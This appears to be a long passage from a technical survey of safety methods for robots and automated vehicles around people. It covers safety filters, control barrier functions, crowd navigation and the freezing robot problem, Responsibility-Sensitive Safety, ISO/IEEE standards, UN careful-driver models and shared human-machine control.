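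This filter is least restrictive because it overrides only actions that could take the state out of the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that a designer can therefore build the task controller without considering safety, and that the best controller behind the filter performs as well as the best safe controller overall. In practice, if the task controller keeps commanding actions that would cross the set's boundary, the filter overrides it repeatedly and the machine jerks back and forth.

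Control barrier functions give a smoother intervention. A barrier function B(x) is non-negative on some safe set, which may be smaller than the maximal one. The filter limits how fast B may fall, with a tighter limit near the boundary. In continuous time the condition is

rate of change of B ≥ −α(B)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so B may not fall at all once it reaches zero. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. For many vehicle models the condition is linear in the action, and a computer can solve this small optimisation problem at every control step.

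In the corridor, the barrier filter brakes earlier than the least-restrictive filter. Let B be the value function V, and suppose that B may lose at most half its value in a step, against the person's worst move. At speed 1 and a gap of 5 m, V is 3. Holding that speed could reduce V to 1, a loss of more than half, so the barrier filter brakes at 5 m. The least-restrictive filter waits until 3 m. A real robot with finely adjustable brakes would begin by slowing down slightly.

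Finding B is difficult. Hsu and colleagues say that existing methods work only for restricted classes of system and scale poorly. *ISAACS* adds that engineers often design barrier functions by hand, and that the guarantee can disappear if the machine reaches the limits of its motors or brakes. Where V is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function, and this has linked the two methods more closely. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a 2026 survey, covers both. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) produces barrier functions using adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a controller and an opponent learn by playing against each other.

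Rollout filters do not need a precomputed function. Before each action, they simulate that action followed by a fallback policy such as braking. They allow the action only if the fallback reaches a set of states already known to be safe without passing through a failure. If people or other disturbances are involved, the simulation must track every state that could result from any permitted behaviour (the forward-reachable set).

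Suppose the corridor robot is at speed 1 with a gap of 7 m and wants to accelerate to 2. Its fallback is to brake and then reverse, and it is known to be safe when it is stopped or reversing with a gap of at least 1 m. In the worst case the gap shrinks to 4 m, then 2 m, then 1 m as the robot comes to rest, so the filter allows the action. A filter that simulates only two steps would reject it, because the robot would still be moving at the end. A short horizon or a poor fallback makes a rollout filter conservative, though still safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this kind by the set of states in which each stays inactive.

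Rollouts suit systems too complicated for a grid. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulate two robot arms handing over a box, then recheck only the riskiest moments with other weights and friction values. This bounds the risk but does not prove safety in the worst case. *CoCoNav* (2026) plans a path among pedestrians that avoids regions where people are likely to be, then checks the plan and switches to a certified fallback if the check fails.

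All these filters keep the system safe by making sure that a safe fallback is always available. Hsu and colleagues prove that this works for any filter with a fallback policy, a monitor and a rule for intervening, under two conditions. The monitor may approve an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. The rule must never choose an action that the monitor rejects if the fallback's own action would pass. If the fallback can keep the system safe at the start, it can then do so after every step, whatever the task controller proposes. The filter may never use the fallback. Designers have applied this reasoning to commands from a human driver, and *Human-AI Safety* proposes applying it to a chatbot's replies.

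### A larger action bound never enlarges the safe set

Suppose the action bound D is contained in a larger bound D′, and the state x is in the safe set for D′. Then some controller π avoids failure from x against any actions D′ allows.

D′ allows everything D allows, so the same π avoids failure against D, and x is therefore in the safe set for D.

The safe set for D′ therefore lies inside the safe set for D. In the corridor, the smallest safe gaps for three bounds on the person's step are:

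| Largest step | Robot stopped | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| 1 m | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| 2 m | none | none | none |

The safe set can shrink abruptly. If a person covers 2 m per step and the robot reverses at 1 m per step, the person gains 1 m each step and can reach the robot from any starting distance. The safe set is then empty, and a filter built on it has no safe action. Passive safety avoids this outcome because it allows contact with a robot at rest.

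### The cost of computing the value function

A grid stores V for every combination of state values, so each extra variable multiplies its size. The race car in *ISAACS* has five variables, two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. Its grid holds about 91 million values, which works out to roughly 39 points per variable, and takes 0.7 GB. At the same resolution, a sixth variable would need about 27 GB and a seventh about 1 TB.

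Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for solving these games at six continuous variables, and Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, puts it at seven. A car described by five variables and a pedestrian described only by two position coordinates already reach seven, and a second pedestrian brings the total to nine.

One way around the limit is to compute a value function for the robot and a single person, and reuse it for everyone nearby. This takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee, because the action that avoids one person may steer the robot into another. Even if the robot can avoid each person separately, it may have no action that avoids them all.

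Another way is to approximate V with a neural network. *ISAACS* trains one network to estimate V, one to control the car and one to choose disturbances that make the controller fail. The disturbance network updates more often than the controller, which preserves the disturbance's advantage in information. The controller also trains against a pool of earlier opponents so that it does not adapt to only one kind of disturbance. The networks were more than a thousand times smaller than the grid, but the learned controller failed from 10.4 percent of the truly safe states when tested against the true worst case, computed from the grid.

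Hsu and colleagues then compared filters built from the trained networks, starting from 395 states in which the task controller alone would have failed:

| Check used by the filter | Runs without failure | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the learned value | 94% | no |
| Rollout against the learned opponent | 99% | no |
| Rollout against every permitted disturbance | 100% | yes, for a finite time |

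The second filter can err because the learned opponent may miss the most damaging move. The third uses the learned controller only to suggest a fallback trajectory, then checks that trajectory against the full forward-reachable set, so it does not depend on the learned value or the learned opponent being right. With a look-ahead of 50 steps, or 5 s, it never failed. A small safety threshold on the learned value also gave no failures, but the threshold needed tuning by hand, and the absence of failures is not a proof. The third filter's proof covers only the look-ahead period unless the rollout ends in a set known to be safe forever.

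The disturbances in these tests were small errors in the car's motion, whereas people can move much further. After 5 s, a pedestrian with a top speed of 2 m/s could be anywhere within 10 m of where they started, and a fallback trajectory fixed in advance has to avoid that whole circle. Rollouts can restore the proof that is lost with neural approximation, but they may allow the controller very few actions when people are nearby.

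Later work has improved the approximations. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training procedure converges locally to an equilibrium between controller and opponent, but not that the learned value has the right sign in every state. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the fact that V can never exceed g. The network learns only a nonnegative amount to subtract from g, so even a badly trained network never classifies a state inside a detected obstacle as safe. It may still wrongly classify a state as safe when a collision is unavoidable from there. Derajić also replaced the grid with a search over sequences of extreme control inputs, which produced training data for systems with up to 13 variables. The abstract fairly calls the results "barrier candidates", since they may work well but have no proof.

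### The freezing robot problem

The second drawback would remain even with unlimited computing power. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) observed that once a robot's surroundings in a crowd become complex enough, its planner classifies every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

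In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that robots make needless detours around dense crowds because they predict people's movements independently of the robot's own. In a crowd, people get through because they make room for one another. Suppose the robot knew exactly where each person would walk if it were not there. When several people approach shoulder to shoulder, those paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go all the way round them even if they would have let it through. Many researchers tried to predict individuals more precisely, because uncertainty about where each person will go grows with time. Trautman accepts that this helps in sparse crowds but argues that it doesn't address the cause of the detours in dense ones.

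Freezing can also be dangerous. In one cafeteria run, a robot trying to get out of people's way hit a wall.

Trautman and Krause criticised planners that used probabilistic predictions, but their argument applies more strongly to worst-case games. The controller in a game can respond to what people do later, which a planner with fixed predictions cannot, but the person in the Isaacs equation never makes room for the robot, because doing so would raise V. Hsu and colleagues name worst-case assumptions about other agents as a source of the freezing robot problem.

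The proposed cure is to predict the robot and the people together. The model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's future path and one over the robot's. It multiplies them all by an interaction term, which contains one factor for each pair of agents at each future time:

1 − α · exp(−r / 2ℓ²)

Here r is the distance between the two agents, α (between 0 and 1) sets the strength of the effect and ℓ sets its range. When the agents are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. When they would collide, it falls to 1 − α, so joint futures with collisions become improbable. In the most probable joint future, each agent usually bends its path a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that future, observes the people again and repeats the calculation. This method assumes that the person will help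 avoid a collision, whereas the Isaacs equation takes the minimum over the person's actions.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months they completed 488 runs, each requiring a robot to cross 6 m of floor among customers who followed no script. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner with it. At densities near 1 person per square metre, that best planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot in every run, which probably influenced how people moved, although the team tried to keep conditions the same for every planner.

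The cooperative planner relies on a stronger assumption about people, that they will notice the robot, understand where it is going and give way. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the prediction is correct and that "presumably, this is untrue". They also found that customers hardly noticed the first version of the robot once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. People responded well after the team gave it a torso-sized body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. People did cooperate, but this depended on the robot's appearance. The results are evidence about average behaviour and cannot replace a proof that covers inattentive people, such as someone looking at a phone.

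### Recent attempts to keep robots moving

Some newer methods rely less on people's cooperation. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot follow groups already walking in a suitable direction, so its benefit depends on someone going the robot's way. A learned policy picks a point to follow, and a short-horizon controller steers towards it while avoiding collisions. The robot froze less often than with the methods used for comparison. The tests included replays of recorded crowds, in which nobody can react to the robot, so the gain does not depend entirely on people stepping aside.

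Simulated tests can also deliberately remove cooperation. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a benchmark in which 20 simulated people avoid one another but ignore the robot, so the robot gains nothing by pushing through. This is a sensible check, but indifferent people are much milder than the worst case. The density is also only about 0.14 people per square metre (20 people in a 12 m by 12 m area), far below the densities in the cafeteria. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities or test the robot at densities outside those used in development. It is therefore hard to tell how far the problem has been solved.

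Another approach keeps the worst-case assumption but builds it into the planner. Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, argue that a filter used purely as a hard constraint can cause deadlock or oscillation, because it may reject an intermediate move that the robot needs to reach its goal. They compute the unsafe states for a robot and a worst-case person in advance, then delete those states from the graph in which the robot searches for a path. The planner therefore routes around them from the outset, which reduces the need for last-moment overrides. They report safer and more efficient navigation than with the methods they compared, both in simulation and in real rooms with people. However, the planner still cannot find a path if every route passes through the deleted states.

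Both drawbacks appear in a simulation by Hu, in which a car meets a person crossing a road. The person could be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 m/s or a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s, and was controlled by a policy trained to cause failures. A neural filter that used only positions and speeds kept the car safe in 77.7 percent of 1,000 trials, and the car finished its task within the 10 s limit in only 37.6 percent. Approximation had removed the filter's safety proof, and the filter was still too cautious to be useful. A filter that narrowed the bound on the person's actions by inferring who they were and where they were going did much better on both safety and completion, but its guarantee holds only if the inferred bound contains whatever the person does.

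## Fixed bounds on reasonable human behaviour

Most drivers follow the car ahead at a distance that would be unsafe if that car could stop instantly, because they assume it cannot. Engineers and standards committees have tried to express these assumptions as numbers, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead or the fastest walking speed to expect from a factory worker. The proof then covers every action within those limits, as in a worst-case game. But the limits describe what is reasonable to expect of people, and some physically possible behaviour falls outside them.

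### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with a car on a busy motorway that has other cars on every side. If one of them swerves into it, it can do nothing, and a car that had to avoid ever being in that position could not leave the car park. They therefore look to tort law, where the duty of care obliges people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Their interpretation of that duty has five rules:

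- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take right of way that others have not given.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the following distance. Suppose the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate b_f. It travels v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops. The rear car, at speed v_r, needs a response time ρ before it brakes. In the worst case it accelerates at a rate a during that time, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches speed v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r and travels at most (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) further. The cars do not touch if the gap between them at the start is larger than

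d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or larger than zero where this is negative. The formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. That is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one, because a gap that has begun to shrink then keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking by the rear car of 4 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m before it brakes, by which time it is doing 22 m/s, and another 60.5 m while braking, which makes 81.5 m. The required gap depends on how hard the designer thinks the front car can brake:

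| Assumed braking of the front car | Its stopping distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 48.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 56.5 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20.0 m | 61.5 m |
| no limit | 0 m | 81.5 m |

If the designer assumes the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² but it brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is 8.3 m too short. In the worst case, the rear car then hits the stationary front car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The formula has some slack, so a rear car that only holds its speed during the response time stops with about 3 m to spare, but the proof does not guarantee this margin.

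In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then respond properly, which means it may accelerate by at most a during the response time and must then brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safety proof is by induction. If the cars start with a safe gap, they can collide only after the situation has become dangerous, and the proper response prevents a collision until the danger is over. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous situation.

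RSS also avoids a problem with worst-case filters computed for one person at a time, where avoiding one person may mean hitting another. Each car ahead only puts an upper limit on how much the rear car may accelerate, so a rear car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the duties with this in mind, since a duty to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind could clash with the duty to brake for the car in front.

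The theorem guarantees that the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. If all road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly, there are no accidents, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". If someone breaks the rules, there may be a crash, but a car that responded properly is not to blame under RSS's definition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked proof of the no-collision part for cars in a single lane. The proof is written in KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used.

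*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a paper from a joint project with Intel, which then owned Mobileye, found that the formula misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. The rear car can hit the front one while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The paper's corrected formula also checks the gap at the moment when the two speeds are equal. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, so the theorem is still correct, but a designer who used the formula without that condition could get a gap that is too small.

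They also object to the numbers used in the formula. Few cars can brake harder than about 10 m/s², but tyres, brake upgrades and even a driver's leg strength affect braking, so any fixed limit holds most of the time but perhaps not always. The rear car's own braking is uncertain too. In the example, if rain halves it to 2 m/s² and the designer still allows for the car ahead braking at 8 m/s², the required gap grows from 56.5 m to 117 m, which nobody would want a car to keep in all weathers. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill, each with its own limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which domain it is in, and an engineer can estimate the probability of that separately.

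### Traffic rules as a bound

RSS considers one pair of cars at a time. Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a more geometric method called set-based online verification. For each nearby road user, the car computes every position the person could occupy at each future moment without exceeding certain physical limits or breaking certain traffic rules. It then checks that its planned path avoids all these positions.

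A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² will travel between 25 m and 69 m in the next 3 s. Traffic rules narrow the predicted region sideways, since the prediction can leave out positions on the wrong side of the road. Without these rules, the prediction would have to allow for any oncoming car swerving across the centre line at any moment, and the controlled car could not use a two-way road.

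In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff (2020) use such bounds in a rollout filter, with a fallback manoeuvre at the end of each verified plan. If the car cannot verify its next plan in time, it carries out the fallback from the last plan that passed. They call the resulting property legal safety: the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In critical situations recorded in city traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users.

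The method has a partial remedy for people who break the rules. Once a driver has crossed the centre line, the prediction no longer assumes that this driver will obey that rule, and the predicted region grows. An RSS designer fixes the braking limit in advance, whereas this method relaxes its assumption about an individual as soon as the car detects a violation. This may still be too late, because the guarantee before the violation depended on the rule, and the car may already be in a state from which no fallback is safe.

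### Separation distances for industrial robots

In a factory, the usual bound is a walking speed. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, describes an alternative to fences called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must stop before that person can reach it. The protective separation distance is

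S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor before being detected, and the two Z terms cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer must assume that the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

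Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then takes 0.4 s to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in those 0.5 s. The robot moves 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.2 m while braking, so the required separation is 1.1 m before the allowances for reach and measurement error. A worker running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m instead of 0.8 m, and reaches the robot while it is still moving unless the allowances make up the other 0.7 m.

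This has much the same form as the passive-safety formula that Mitsch and colleagues proved, with V set to 1.6 m/s. That figure is a walking speed from an older standard for positioning light curtains and similar safeguards. Assuming a walking speed is more defensible in a workplace than on a street, because an employer can train workers, forbid running and keep children out. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated these requirements from the technical specification.

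### Which properties to bound, and who picks the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the RSS parameters, since these determine what a driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. The engineering association IEEE instead standardised the list of quantities that need a limit. Its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, covers what IEEE (2022) calls reasonably foreseeable behaviour, defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of a set of common driving situations, developers must consider limits on certain properties of the other road users, among them the following:

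| Situation | Properties of the other road user |
|---|---|
| The automated car follows someone | hardest braking |
| It drives beside someone | sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Someone follows it | hardest acceleration, weakest braking, response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses | speed, rate of turning, response time |
| Someone is hidden from view at a junction | acceleration forwards and sideways, hardest braking, rate of turning |

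The standard leaves the values to the developer. A companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how to choose values that suit the context, update them as a situation develops and validate them by checking how the safety model behaves with them (IEEE, 2025). An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds further situations and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer.

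Choosing a value for a bound is harder than listing the property it limits, because published measurements vary widely. The working group's review of 30 technical documents found maximum pedestrian speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking and 4.0 m/s for jogging in laboratory tests, and 12.4 m/s for people running across junctions, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. If the designer assumed the lowest of these speeds, the car in the opening example could pass pedestrians more than 2.7 m from the lane, but assuming the highest would raise that distance to 18.6 m.

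In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to obtain the values from recorded traffic. They used almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, and for most properties took the largest observed value as the limit. In 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s. In 328 cases, the hardest braking by a vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s². The weakest braking by a vehicle behind was 0.0001 m/s², and a designer who adopted that value would in effect assume that following drivers do not brake.

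The figure of 2.01 m/s² is far below the braking any car can manage, because nobody on that road had to brake in an emergency while the drone was filming. At the campus speed limit of 50 km/h, with the other RSS values as before, the original formula gives a required gap of zero if the front car's braking is limited to 2.01 m/s², compared with 34 m if the limit is 8 m/s². The zero is also an instance of the flaw that Koopman and colleagues found, since the rear car now brakes harder than the front one. Their correction raises the gap to 6 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the car 6 m behind hits it after about 1.1 s at a relative speed of roughly 10 m/s. Certad and colleagues reasonably suggest using their numbers to set up tests. Using them as limits in a safety proof would require far more data, especially on emergencies, because a longer recording can raise an observed maximum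 but never lower it.

### The careful driver in UN vehicle rules

Some vehicle regulations do set numerical bounds. German rules for automated driving allow a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to the IEEE working group's overview. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane on a motorway, includes two models of a careful human driver in an annex. A simulation puts each model in the place of the automated car while another vehicle cuts in, pulls out to reveal an obstacle, or brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car must avoid it too.

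In the first model, the driver notices a vehicle cutting in once it is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to assess the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² in 0.6 s. The driver reacts only if a collision is less than 2 s away.

The second model brakes in proportion to anticipated danger. Its distance formula is much like that of RSS, with a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², maximum braking of 6 m/s² and a limit of 7 m/s² on the other vehicle's braking. When it follows a car and both are travelling at 20 m/s, it begins to slow down gently at a gap of about 40 m and brakes at the full 4 m/s² from about 22 m.

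*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. The events came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. The researchers removed each driver's evasive braking from the record and let a model brake instead. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers did, and crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision. The second braked much earlier than the drivers did, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

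The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers, because it included only near-crashes, in which the driver by definition avoided a collision, and left out distracted drivers. Even so, the three crashes show that the first model can class a collision as unpreventable when an ordinary attentive driver prevented it. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement if regulations are to rely on them.

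In June 2026, a UN forum adopted new, less specific rules for fully automated driving, which require the driving to match or exceed that of a competent human (UN News, 2026). *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley on the draft of one of the two new instruments, describes the driving performance requirements as general and qualitative.

The proposed guidance uses the careful driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and could, for example, use a reference driver like those in Regulation 157 or a set of rules about behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that no single approach is presumed better. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. A separate draft UN Regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the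 contracting parties object (United Nations, 2026).

### Safety claims or allocations of responsibility

Critics of RSS object that it guarantees a car will not be at fault, rather than that it will be safe. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) contrasts a policy that prevents accidents when every car follows it with the RSS guarantee that a car following the policy will not be held responsible. Intel encouraged this reading with its claim, quoted in Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017), that the car "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed".

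Even the claim about blame is less certain than it looks, because blame depends on when the situation became dangerous, and two cars with sensing delays may register that moment at different times. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, accepts the no-collision result as a theorem but treats the claim about responsibility as an informal argument, useful for attributing liability.

Defenders of fixed bounds argue that no stronger guarantee is practical, since a car that allowed for every possible behaviour would block traffic and confuse the people around it. They are right, but this does not show that any particular bound is the correct one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and the line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

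They can also point to the fifth rule of Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Whoever is at fault, a car that finds an object suddenly in its path must swerve into the next lane if it can do so without causing another crash, even if that breaks the rules on lane markings. So RSS does not permit a car to drive into someone merely because that person made the mistake. But the rule helps only when the car can still avoid a crash, and a car that follows too closely often can't.

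Reading the braking limit as a prediction gives a different answer from reading it as an allocation of responsibility when a driver brakes hard for a good reason. Suppose the rules set the limit at 6 m/s², and a driver brakes at 8 m/s² because a child has run into the road. An automated car 48.2 m behind responds properly and still hits the driver's car. Under RSS, the automated car is not at fault because the driver in front broke the assumption, but that driver did what almost anyone would want. The limit was wrong as a prediction and seems unfair as a way to assign responsibility. Carmakers could enforce the limit by building cars that cannot brake harder than 6 m/s², but Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes.

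IEEE has described its standard, IEEE 2846, in conflicting ways. The overview from 2022 presents it as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. The working group's page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios and that it excludes errors of perception and prediction. The second description is more accurate. A regulator can decide what drivers are entitled to assume about one another, but nobody can say how safe the automated car is without measuring how often people brake harder than 6 m/s².

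## Sharing control with a human operator

When a person operates a machine, its controller can blend the person's commands with its own, correct them or refuse them. Some designers model the operator's habits with probabilities and compute how much help keeps the risk of failure below a limit. Others model only the machine and its surroundings, and have the controller block any command that would lead to failure.

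### Markov decision processes and stochastic games

A Markov decision process models decisions whose outcomes are partly random. In each state the controller picks an action, which has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. For example, the command "forward" might move a wheelchair ahead with probability 0.95 and make it slip sideways with probability 0.05. A strategy is a rule for picking actions, and it may include random choices. Once a designer has fixed the strategy, chance alone determines what happens, so a computer can calculate the probability of a failure or the average time the task takes. Synthesis searches for a strategy that keeps these numbers within specified limits.

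If the designer knows how often the operator makes each choice, the designer can model those choices as additional random events. Otherwise, the designer can use a stochastic game, in which the controller chooses in some states and the operator in others. The controller's strategy must then meet its limits whatever the operator chooses. The result is still a probability or an average, because other events remain random.

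### A drone operator who makes mistakes

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) applies both models to a drone that watches a road network. The journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016), uses the same kind of mission. The map has six waypoints to photograph and some restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an enemy is more likely to detect the drone. The drone mostly flies itself. The operator steers the camera and asks for another loop around a waypoint if the picture is poor. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses the next road.

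In the probabilistic version, a counter records how many camera tasks the operator has done. At each task, the workload is low or high with equal probability. The chance of a good picture is p_L under low workload and p_H ≤ p_L under high workload. Once the counter reaches a threshold T, fatigue multiplies both chances by a factor f. After a bad picture, the drone circles again and the operator retries.

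With p_L = 0.9 and p_H = 0.8, a fresh operator succeeds in 85 percent of attempts and needs 1.18 attempts per waypoint on average. If f is 0.7, a tired operator succeeds in about 60 percent and needs 1.68. Each loop takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 units per waypoint, compared with the 60 units the drone needs to fly between neighbouring points. The operator's choice of roads affected the results much more than fatigue did.

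The combined model of drone and operator has about 60,000 states. PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, computes the best flight plan for a given operator. In one mission, the drone must photograph three waypoints using as little fuel as possible. The best plan uses 8 units of fuel if the operator always avoids restricted zones, and 5 if the operator tends to choose a road through a zone, but the second plan takes the drone through that zone. PRISM can also compute the trade-off between speed and risk. The fastest plan for this mission takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average, while a plan that never enters them takes at least 1,040 time units.

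The synthesised plan is optimal on average for an operator who matches the model. A single flight can still end badly unless the designer sets the permitted risk to zero. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they invented the model's numbers, following trends in research on human performance. In one study they cite, people watching for rare signals began to respond less often after as little as 3 minutes, and eventually settled at 70 to 80 percent of their initial rate.

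Road choices are hard to predict, so the second version treats them as moves in a stochastic game. An operator with complete freedom could send the drone round the same loop forever, so the designer assumes that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone with some fixed probability, which the designer could estimate from training records. If the operator never leaves the choice to the drone, the plan's guaranteed average time for the three-waypoint mission rises to about 3,500 units.

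A designer can also choose an assumption between these extremes by allowing any mixture of a few known patterns of choice. Feng and colleagues call the set of allowed mixtures an admissible operating region. It is the probabilistic counterpart of an action bound. A larger region covers more operators but lengthens the guaranteed mission time.

### Blending the operator's commands with the machine's

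In the drone mission, the operator and the machine make separate decisions. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016), they decide on every movement together. The paper's example is a wheelchair that must cross a room without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. The user does not know how the vacuum cleaner tends to move, but the machine has a probabilistic model of its movement.

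The method starts from a human strategy, which gives the probability of each command in each state. The probabilities allow for fatigue, confusion and errors in the interface, such as a brain-computer interface that misreads the user. Jansen and colleagues estimate the strategy from recorded commands with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain what the person did. They then combine it with a strategy for the machine:

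blended(s, a) = b(s) · human(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) · machine(s, a)

Each term is the probability of action a in state s. The blending function b(s) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the user has in that state. A designer might choose 0.1 near the vacuum cleaner and a much higher value elsewhere. Because the formula blends probabilities rather than movements, if the user steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, the system picks one of the two at random. Averaging the two movements could lead straight into the obstacle.

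The designer fixes b, and a solver looks for the machine strategy that changes the user's behaviour least. It minimises the largest difference between the blended and human probabilities of any action, subject to these conditions:

- The probability of failure from the starting state is at most λ.
- The action probabilities in each state add up to 1 and satisfy the blending formula.
- The probability of failure is 1 in a failure state. In any other state it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely the blended strategy makes each of them.

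The last condition multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown failure probabilities, so the problem is a nonlinear program. If the program has no solution, no machine strategy can meet the limit with that blending function b. The designer can then let the solver choose b as well.

The nonlinear program was practical only for very small examples. For larger ones, Jansen and colleagues first adjust the probabilities in the model of the user's unassisted behaviour until the model meets the specification. They then insert the resulting failure probabilities into the program as constants, which makes it linear. The solution still meets the specification, but it may change the user's behaviour more than necessary.

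Five people steered a simulated wheelchair. The model for one participant, on an 8-by-8 grid with one moving obstacle, had 2,304 states. The specification required a probability of at least 0.7 of reaching the exit without a crash. The participant's own strategy achieved 0.546, the machine's 0.906 and a blend of the two 0.747. In simulation, the blend avoided a crash in roughly 70 percent of runs, as expected. A 12-by-12 grid took about four minutes to solve. Adding a second obstacle to the 8-by-8 grid increased the model to 82,944 states, and the computer ran out of memory.

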